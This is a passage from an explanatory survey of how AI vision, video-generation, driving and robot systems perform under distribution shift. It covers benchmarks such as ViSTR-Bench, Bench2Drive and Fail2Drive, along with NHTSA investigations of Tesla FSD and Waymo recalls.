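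*EgoPass-Bench* (2026) asks about objects that might get in the way of a person wearing a camera. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol more frames for the same questions raised its accuracy from 45.5% to 57.5% overall, and from 8.5% to 33.9% on questions about turning. But sharper images can help more than extra frames. In Song and colleagues' comparison, scores on 11 tests rose clearly more with higher resolution, and scores on only three rose clearly more with denser sampling.

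### ViSTR-Bench

In *ViSTR-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use continuous motion. Their 1,340 two-choice questions cover 15 tasks, with clips from driving recordings, sports broadcasts, indoor scans and their own filming. If a clip would have shown the outcome, such as a ball going into a net, they cut it just before that point. They also discarded questions that a person could answer from one frame or from common sense.

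The table shows accuracy for people and for the best model tested, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on. The last column gives the score from always choosing the most common answer for each task.

| Task | People | GPT-5.4 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way is a person turning? | 100.0% | 76.6% | 53.1% |
| Which of two vehicles is faster? | 97.0% | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| Is the marked vehicle moving? | 90.6% | 57.1% | 64.3% |
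| Will the block tower stay up? | 94.4% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Will the basketball go in? | 81.5% | 46.8% | 57.3% |
| Will removing this stick disturb the others? | 98.8% | 47.0% | 54.2% |
| All 15 tasks | 91.0% | 62.0% | 57.9% |

Only three of the models scored higher overall than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. GPT-5.4 received just 16 frames per clip, which may explain some of its errors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro received the original videos and scored only 53.6%. When Gemini received sampled frames instead, it scored 52.0% with the frames in order and 51.9% with them shuffled.

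Li and colleagues also checked whether the difficulty lay in predicting what would happen next. They took 20 basketball clips and restored the ending, which showed whether the ball went in. People then answered correctly every time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 60% of the clips. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model often failed to follow the ball at all. Of 600 errors the model made in the main test, Li and colleagues attributed only seven to picking the wrong object and 165 to misjudging how an object was moving.

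Explicit geometry helped GPT-5.4 locate objects relative to a moving camera. When Li and colleagues added extra views of each scene, generated by the reconstruction model VGGT-Ω, its accuracy rose from 63.4% to 80.2%. In another task, a written summary of the motion between frames raised accuracy from 78.6% to 83.9%. The gain was three questions out of 56, and always choosing the most common answer also scores 83.9%.

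### Scores of newer models

The ViSTR-Bench results don't include the leading models of late 2026, which do much better on some other tests. Song and colleagues removed the questions in their audit that models could answer by shortcuts, then selected 840 of the hardest that remained. GPT-6 Astra, using software tools to search and enlarge the frames, answered 79.3% correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.5% and human volunteers 55.0%. On the questions about time, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.7% and people 68.0%.

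The human scores are consistent with a sample of only about 100 answers, so they are uncertain by roughly 10 points. The tools raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy by about 20 points on the same questions.

On EgoPass-Bench, two people averaged 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%. For 394 objects, the researchers asked both how the object was moving and how it related to the camera wearer's path. GPT-6 Astra answered 91% of the motion questions and 66% of the path questions correctly, so on these clips it mostly perceived the motion but often failed to work out what it meant for the wearer. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 benchmarks, lists temporal consistency and precise geometry among the larger remaining gaps.

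The kind of question also affects how capable a model appears. On *VGenST-Bench* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses AI-generated videos, Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% and people scored 99.0%. The same model scored 50.7% on ViSTR-Bench. The VGenST-Bench average includes simple questions about which objects are present, and accuracy fell sharply on questions that required reasoning. In *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026), the open model Qwen3.6-27B correctly answered 73.3% of basic observation questions but only 39.2% of questions about what would have happened if something had been different.

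### Naming, timing and locating an event

A model can correctly answer "a collision" just because the question mentions two cars. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (Osmanli, Cheng and Gong, 2026) therefore required models to name a physical event, give its start and end times, and draw a box around it. The test used 1,560 clips of cooking, object handling and traffic, covering gravity, fluids, collisions, deformation, friction and changes of state.

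They scored both times and boxes by intersection over union. If an event lasts from second 2 to second 4 and the model predicts 3 to 5, the two intervals overlap for one of the three seconds they cover together, for a score of 0.33.

| Model | Naming the event | Timing | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.687 | 0.183 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 0.481 | 0.455 | 0.034 |
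| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 0.378 | 0.560 | 0.073 |
| VideoLLaMA3, 7 billion | 0.319 | 0.547 | 0.042 |

The highest location score among the ten models was 0.073, which is the score two boxes of equal size get when they share about 14% of their area. The model that was best at naming events was among the worst at timing them, so naming an event correctly is little evidence that a model found it.

The low location scores may partly reflect faulty labels. Software produced the descriptions and boxes, and Osmanli and colleagues checked only about 120 of them by hand. They report no human score, so the highest realistic score is unknown. All ten models were also fairly small, open models.

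The paper ranks models by a combined score:

combined score = −⅓ · [ln(1 − name + ε) + ln(1 − time + ε) + ln(1 − place + ε)]

where ε is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Osmanli and colleagues intended this score to be high only when all three parts are good, but the formula doesn't ensure it. With ε = 0.001, a clip with a perfect name and no overlap in time or place scores 2.3, while one with 0.8 on all three parts scores only 1.6. The separate scores are therefore more informative.

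### An hour of video

Long videos are difficult because most frames are redundant, while the important evidence may be brief or spread over distant moments (Meng, Tan and colleagues, *Watch, Remember, Reason*, 2026). Researchers usually test long-video understanding by asking questions about a recording. One popular test, Video-MME, uses clips of up to an hour, according to Epoch AI's page on it. *WeMM-Video* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 86.4% on this test. The test's creators acknowledge on the Video-MME website that scores are approaching the maximum even though users still notice clear failures.

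The benchmark's second version scores groups of related questions for consistency. In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4 and human experts 90.7, according to the website Flecto. The scoring may explain part of the drop. A model that independently got each of four questions right 85% of the time would get all four right only 52% of the time. But the experts were scored the same way, so the scoring can't explain their lead.

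On 1H-VideoQA, Google's test with hour-long videos, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached about 90% and beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to a Google chart that the website Agentpedia describes. When Google ran this test on Gemini 2.5, it sampled one frame per second, with a limit of 7,200 frames instead of the usual 256. Newer Gemini models can choose which parts of a video to inspect. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) reports that this cut the tokens per question on one long-video test from 397,600 to 47,700, while accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.5%.

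A model that does as well with an eighth of the tokens is probably finding a few relevant moments. That is useful for searching recordings, but it says little about how much a model can remember. A system that can go back to the video doesn't need to retain it. With a live camera, the system has to decide what to keep before it knows what someone will ask. Meng and colleagues describe this as a memory that the system updates after each frame:

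new memory = update(old memory, current frame, question)

If the question comes an hour later, the system has to make each update without knowing what it will be asked. An early error can also be permanent, because the system may have discarded the evidence needed to correct it.

Even models that can search do somewhat worse on longer videos. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 all scored lower on Song and colleagues' questions about videos longer than ten minutes, though GPT-6 Astra's score dropped the least. Giving the reference model more frames raised its score by 5 points or more on 18 of 30 tests with videos averaging at least five minutes, and on nine tests its score was still rising at 600 frames.

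### Surprise as a test of physical expectation

Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. Psychologists use this to study what infants know but can't say, a method called violation of expectation. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains how researchers adapt the method to video models. They measure a model's error in predicting each frame, which they call surprise, on two matching clips, one possible and one impossible. The model is right if the impossible clip produces more surprise, so guessing is right half the time.

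*IntPhys* (2018) introduced an early test of this kind, with short computer-generated clips of objects that behave normally or, for example, disappear while hidden. In one experiment, 540 people each rated 40 clips from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). Both people and models made more errors when the impossible event happened out of view. To detect such an event, a model has to retain information about the object while it is hidden. If the model processes three seconds of video at a time and the object stays hidden for four, at some point none of the frames it is processing show the object.

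V-JEPA was designed around prediction. During training, software hides parts of a video and the model predicts an embedding of what is missing, rather than the exact pixels. It therefore doesn't need to predict details such as the position of every leaf. Its surprise is the distance between two embeddings:

surprise = ‖predicted embedding − actual embedding‖

A 2025 paper on V-JEPA, cited in *GEOPHYS* (2026), is titled *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. If that claim is right, a model can acquire some physical expectations just by predicting ordinary video, without human labels.

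*IntPhys 2* (2025) tests whether models understand that objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. Its scenes are more complex than those in the original *IntPhys*, with changing shadows and moving cameras. Most models scored around 50%, the same as guessing, while people were almost perfect. These results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

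### Whether video generators obey physics

Video generators allow a more direct test, because researchers can measure what happens in the generated videos. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, gave eight generators the opening image and a description of each of 40 simple experiments, then tracked the objects in the resulting 1,280 videos.

They chose quantities that don't depend on the scale or speed of the video. For example, a ball thrown at 45° with speed v, under gravity g, rises to a height of v²/4g and lands at a distance of v²/g. The height is therefore a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed or the strength of gravity, and researchers can check this in pixels. Most measurements with an error e receive a score of

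score = 1 / (1 + |e|/a)

where a is the error that earns half marks. In a pendulum experiment with a = 0.20, an error of 5% scores 0.8 and an error of 20% scores 0.5. The final score, out of 100, also gives 15% of the weight to whether objects stay consistent from frame to frame. Videos that fail this check get no credit for physics.

| Experiment | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan2.2 | CogVideoX1.5 |
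|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water level in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pendulums of different mass | 80.4 | 72.6 | 35.6 | 40.4 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 7.5 |
| Melting of floating ice | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Melting of ice with a stone inside | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
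| All 40 experiments | 57.8 | 54.9 | 35.7 | 18.8 |

Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, yet the average score was only 26.6. The balls evidently looked normal as they fell but didn't accelerate correctly.

The measuring software seems reliable in simple conditions, since animations that followed the laws exactly scored 97.5 for physics on average. Its reliability on generated videos is less certain. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of videos, the software's ranking matched a person's 51.6% of the time, although two people agreed only 56.6% of the time. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human ratings, with separate scores for 13 physical laws.

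### Does realistic video show understanding?

Developers often treat better video as a sign of better understanding. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes a model that generates and edits video as "a leap forward in world understanding". The probe experiments described earlier give this view some support, since they found more 3D information in the video generator WAN2.1 than in a model trained for 3D reconstruction.

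Critics reply that a generator can imitate how events usually look without representing their causes. In *PVBench* (2026), some of the generators with the best visual quality ranked lower on physics, and all were weak on collisions and energy. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* that leading generators succeeded on fewer than 25% of tasks that required logical reasoning. The generators produced more plausible physics when first given a vision-language model's explanation of the situation, which suggests they had not inferred the consequences on their own.

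The disagreement is partly about whether a model "understands" the physical world if it contains information about it, as the probes suggest, but doesn't apply that information reliably in new situations, as the measured videos suggest.

The two ice experiments show why unusual situations are a better test. When plain ice melts in a glass, the water level stays the same, so a generator can succeed by leaving the waterline unchanged. If 900 g of ice contains a 50 g stone with a volume of 20 cm³, the floating ice and stone displace 950 cm³ of water. Once the ice melts, the meltwater and the sunken stone take up only 920 cm³, so the level falls. Seedance 2.5 scored 95.6 on the plain ice, but all eight generators scored zero for physics on the ice with the stone.

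## Tests in which the system acts: simulated driving and robots

A system that acts partly determines which images it has to process. When a car acts on a mistake about what it sees, its camera then records a different view, whereas a model's wrong answer about a video clip doesn't change the next clip. The acting system's own errors can therefore cause distribution shift even if the weather, roads and camera stay the same.

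### How errors build up

Many driving systems learn by imitation. Developers record camera images and an expert's steering, then train a network to predict the steering from the images. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from beside the kerb. If the network steers slightly too far right, the next view differs a little from the training images, which makes another error more likely. After a few seconds the car may be in a position that the training data doesn't cover.

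Ross and Bagnell, two robotics researchers, proved in 2010 that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a system has a probability ε of making an error at each of T steps, as long as it is still in situations an expert would reach. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first error. An error at the first step then spoils all T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives

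expected number of bad steps ≤ ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second with an error rate of 0.01%, and one error can make every later step bad. On average, it would take at most about 0.5 bad steps in a 10-second drive and about 50 in a 100-second drive, so a drive ten times as long can have a hundred times as many. If each error affected only one step, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1. Most real errors do less harm than this worst case, since a car that drifts a few centimetres can usually steer back.

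Corrective data can slow this growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds, which *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes as follows:

1. The expert and the network share control, with the expert choosing the action a proportion β of the time and the network the rest.
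2. The expert labels every situation that comes up with the correct action.
3. Developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and retrain the network on the whole collection.

The training data thus includes the network's own mistakes and the right responses to them. If the expert can recover from any single error with at most u bad steps, the expected number of bad steps is at most about u · T · ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the network itself reaches. With u = 5 and the same error rate, the limit for the 100-second drive falls from 50 bad steps to 0.5. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a car-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods. Letting a half-trained network steer on a real road is dangerous, which is one reason to collect such data in a simulator.

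### Why recorded driving misleads

Open-loop evaluation compares a system's planned path with the recorded path of a human driver. The system never carries out its plan, so errors can't build up. The comparison can also give the more dangerous of two systems the better score.

For example, suppose drivers in 100 recordings travel at 10 metres per second. In 99 recordings, the driver holds that speed for three seconds. In the other, the driver brakes for a pedestrian at 4 metres per second squared during the last second. One system always continues at the same speed. Its position after three seconds is right in 99 recordings and 2 m too far forward in the other, for an average error of 2 cm. Another system brakes correctly for the pedestrian but otherwise drives at 9 metres per second. Its average error is about 3 m, roughly 150 times that of the first system, even though the first system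 would hit the pedestrian.

NAVSIM, a test that uses real recordings, replaces the distance from the human path with a simulation of the plan's consequences. Software moves the car along its planned path for four seconds while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The score is

score = no collision · on the road · (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12

where each part lies between 0 and 1. A car that causes a crash with another vehicle scores zero, however closely it followed the human driver until then. But the car plans only once, from the original images. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, accordingly classes NAVSIM as open-loop.

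Waymo's set of rare events also uses recordings, but people rate several possible paths for each event, so a plan can score well without matching what the driver did. This removes one fault of the distance measure, though the system still doesn't have to deal with the results of its own actions.

In a closed-loop test, the system has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. *Lao Siji* describes three such tests, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, which reconstruct real scenes in 3D and generate the view from wherever the car goes, including places the original camera never went, such as beside the kerb. In the AlpaSim version used for *Lao Siji*, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so a driver behind won't brake if the car stops unexpectedly.

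### Current results on Bench2Drive

CARLA is a driving simulator with computer-drawn towns and traffic that can react to the car. Bench2Drive, a widely used test built on it, has 44 types of scenario. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Bench2Drive's training data contain 2 million labelled frames from 12 towns and 23 weather conditions.

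The success rate is the share of routes that a car completes without a serious infraction. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the driving score as the share of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction. A car that completes 90% of a route and commits two infractions, with penalty factors of 0.6 and 0.7, scores 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%.

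*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compared 17 systems on the test's 220 routes. The table shows five of these systems. PLUTO receives the true positions of all road users from the simulator, so it does not need cameras.

| System | Input | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 86.8 | 69.1% |
| SimLingo | Cameras | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| PLUTO | True positions | 64.7 | 35.9% |
| Drive-JEPA | Front camera | 64.5 | 36.8% |
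| VAD | Cameras | 38.7 | 17.3% |

Even the best system failed on three routes in ten. PLUTO had perfect information about the scene but did much worse than two camera systems, so such information was evidently not enough for good driving. To separate perception from planning, the researchers replaced PLUTO's true positions with features that VAD had extracted from camera images, and the driving score fell only from 64.7 to 61.4. Giving a version of VAD the true information raised its score from 44.3 to 48.8, while changing its design and training raised it to 56.4 with cameras alone. Planning was therefore the larger problem for these two systems, in a simulator whose images were like those they were trained on.

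*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a car can score well on comfort, one of Bench2Drive's secondary measures, by getting stuck, because a stationary car never brakes or turns sharply. The system with the highest comfort score in its comparison completed only 7.3% of the routes successfully. The paper also lists a driving score of 64.2 for DriveAdapter, but *Bench2Drive-Plan* lists 55.0, so a gap of a few points between results from different papers is weak evidence that one system drives better than another.

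### New obstacles in familiar places

Bench2Drive tests systems on the types of scenario they trained on, with the same 3D models of cars and obstacles. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of CARLA routes to measure the effect of changing the scenario. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard scenario and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian or a car parked at an odd angle.

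The seven learned systems tested lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. The table shows the four strongest alongside a driver that follows hand-written rules and receives true positions.

| System | Input | Success, standard routes | Success, altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
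| SimLingo | Front camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Rule-based driver | True positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the rule-based driver to cover the new scenarios, so its score shows that the altered routes can be driven but is not evidence that rules generalise better. Among the learned systems, PlanT 2.0 scored highest on the standard routes but lower than TransFuser++ on the altered ones. SimLingo is built on a model pretrained on images and text, yet its score fell more than those of TransFuser++ and HiP-AD.

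The largest losses came when the car needed to do something new, such as stopping and waiting at a road blocked by trucks or hay bales. PlanT 2.0 did especially badly in these situations even though it received the exact position of every obstacle. In one case, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. Better perception alone wouldn't prevent such failures, because they come from planning.

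All four systems failed when a wall blocked the road, and their scores fell from around 100 to zero. Four of the five walls carried a full-size picture of a road, which SimLingo treated as a continuation of the real one. The picture can't fully explain the failures, because the systems also failed at the plain wall, and because TransFuser++ failed despite having lidar, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it.

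These routes average 219 metres, or about 16 seconds of driving at 50 kilometres an hour. Short routes make it easier to find the cause of a failure, but they leave little time for small errors to build up. *BLUE* (2026), which introduces another driving model, therefore adds Longest6 v2, a test with longer routes.

### New towns and weather

Changing the town can harm performance much more. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained three systems by reinforcement learning in one CARLA town and tested them in four others, where their average success rates were 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8%. The system with the lowest success rate also had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 kilometres an hour against about 11 for the others. It may have been more careful or just driven more slowly. The other towns included a large motorway network and roads on several levels, so the systems faced new driving tasks as well as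 new scenery.

The effect of weather is harder to find in these results. Bench2Drive's training data already cover its weather conditions, so a good score doesn't show that a system can handle unfamiliar weather. Mallak and Maalouf did isolate the effect of weather in the simulator experiments described earlier, where moderate rain did far less harm than darkness.

### A simulated humanoid in new rooms

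Robots often learn by imitation too. The creator of a set of robot challenges explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. He had expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but the company Physical Intelligence's robots did both with vision alone.

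General multimodal models can now control robots by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine of them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised for five episodes and afterwards kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then scored on ten episodes, each with a different room, lighting, layout and task details such as the melody to play.

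OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor and walking to a goal. It succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks. Every model always walked to its goal. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

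The best model succeeded at some tasks in rooms and lighting it had not practised in. But every scored episode changed several things at once, and there were no matching episodes in a familiar room, so the test doesn't measure how much the changes reduced accuracy. The dishwasher and laundry failures were probably due more to difficulty handling objects than to unfamiliar rooms, since nearly every attempt failed.

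Test results also depend on how a model controls the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. A score therefore reflects the combination of model, software and robot.

### Real robots at work

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. A second Gemini model kept track of the overall job, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

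This is stronger evidence than a simulation would give about that job in those factories. However, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Technology), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration or the pace of the line. With 25 attempts, 24 successes (96%) would be consistent with a true rate from about 80% to almost 100%. With 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%. The meaning of the 96% also depends on what counts as one attempt. If it is the rate for each bracket and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only 44% of the time.

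A factory also limits distribution shift, because the parts, bins and lighting change little. The same model's success rate varied widely on other tasks. The Chinese outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi), in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), reports 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model had scored 0%, 29% and 0% on these tasks.

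General models are improving quickly on real robots as well. The robotics company XDOF tests them on a two-armed robot, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, as 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. In November 2026, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of their tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but XDOF's results also show rapid improvement.

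### From simulation to the real world

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on the simulated humanoid and 41.2% on the real arms, but the robots and tasks were different, so these scores don't measure the gap between simulation and reality. Measuring that gap would require the same system to do the same tasks in both. A simulator could rank systems correctly but overstate all their success rates, which would make it useful for choosing between systems but not for deciding whether one is safe.

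Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their CARLA results carry over directly to real roads, and *Bench2Drive-Plan* gives one reason for caution. The researchers added camera images to five planners that already received the true positions of road users. The images brought no consistent benefit in CARLA, but three of the five planners improved on NAVSIM's real recordings. Real images may contain useful cues, such as a pedestrian's glance towards the road, that are missing from both the list of positions and the simulated images. If so, tests in CARLA underestimate how much driving depends on vision, and the small loss when PLUTO switched to camera features might be larger on a real street.

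## Deployed vehicles: investigations, recalls and crash rates

Vehicles on public roads encounter real fog, floods and roadworks, and their mistakes can hurt people. In the United States, much of the public evidence about them comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use. NHTSA can then investigate, and a company that finds a safety defect has to file a recall. When the defect is in software, the company usually fixes it with an update, so the cars don't need to go back to a garage.

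A driving system can make a mistake at three stages. It may miss something, such as a closure sign. It may see the sign but misinterpret it, for example by applying it to the wrong lane. Or it may interpret the scene correctly but choose a dangerous action. Changes in weather and light mostly affect the first stage, while an unfamiliar situation can cause errors at any stage. Four NHTSA files opened since 2024, one on Tesla and three on Waymo, are detailed enough to separate these stages at least partly.

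### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It observes the road only with cameras, a choice that carmakers still dispute. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

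NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. A Tesla killed a pedestrian in one of them, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, with no further deaths. NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

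NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation, describes two failures. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

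The second failure is now the main subject of the investigation. NHTSA described the problem in 2024 as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and in 2026 as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. A camera system that sometimes loses sight of the road may be acceptable if the driver knows when to take over and does so in time.

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a stationary vehicle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 42 m before braking, and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 55 m. The warning therefore has to come at least 97 m before the vehicle, or about 3.5 seconds away at that speed. If fog limits visibility to 60 m, even software that detects the vehicle as soon as it is visible will warn the driver too late to stop. The software has to respond to the fog, either by warning the driver earlier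 or by slowing the car to about 73 kilometres an hour, from which the same driver could stop within 60 m.

A detector that warns readily also produces many false alarms. For example, suppose visibility is dangerously poor for one minute in every 1,000. A detector that catches 95% of those minutes but also gives an alert in 1% of ordinary minutes is right only about 9% of the time when it gives an alert:

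0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

Drivers may learn to ignore such a detector, and a company has a reason to make its alerts rarer or less intrusive. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked for the detector's counts of correct and false alarms, and for details of any changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. The letter doesn't give Tesla's reasons.

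Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if it had already been installed. This implies that it would probably have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA has doubts about both the original and the updated detector, and in March 2026 it was still looking into six more recent incidents.

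It is unclear from these documents whether the images had lost the information needed to find the missed vehicles, or still contained it and FSD failed to use it. NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test its detectors, which would help answer this. It also asked for internal Tesla material related to a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

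NHTSA's letter limits the investigation to reduced visibility that the vehicle can't clear, and gives general rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may deal with. The file is therefore not evidence about how FSD performs on ordinary dark or wet roads, conditions in which many of the laboratory tests found large losses.

Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. The inquiry was apparently still open in December, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) described it as continuing. That article, which is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence, also reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November, changed how the car sets its speed in bad weather. Nothing in NHTSA's summaries or letter restricts FSD to clear conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla to justify public statements including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate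 in all conditions".

### Waymo on a flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, covers 3,791 vehicles and defines the defect as a vehicle slowing but not stopping after it detects a potentially impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

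Seeing the water was therefore not the problem. Interpreting it may have been, because the car had to judge whether it could get through, and sensors that observe the surface of muddy water can't measure its depth. The remaining question was what to do while uncertain. Suppose p is the probability that the water is too deep, and driving into deep water is k times as harmful as stopping for no reason. Stopping is the better choice when

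p · k > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 50, the car should stop whenever p exceeds about 2%. A system with a good estimate of p would still make the wrong choice if its developers had set k too low, or if it treated slowing down as a safe compromise. The recall report doesn't include the probability the car assigned or the rule it followed, so it is unclear how much of the error came from interpretation and how much from the decision.

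On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where its whole affected fleet could drive while it developed a permanent fix. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

### Waymo in construction zones

The construction-zone recall involves errors at more than one stage. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the closure signs. They may have failed to detect the signs, or detected them but failed to interpret them.

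On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said its system had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a decision error, since a car may have detected the cones but driven between them anyway to avoid something it rated as more dangerous. The second is an error of perception or interpretation. Waymo's explanation does not establish how much each contributed.

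The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better, and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. With advance notice of a closure, the car no longer depends entirely on recognising a sign, but this doesn't help with unannounced closures.

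All cars capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June, but the problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In the last three, cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident that week, a Waymo car tried to pass highway police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

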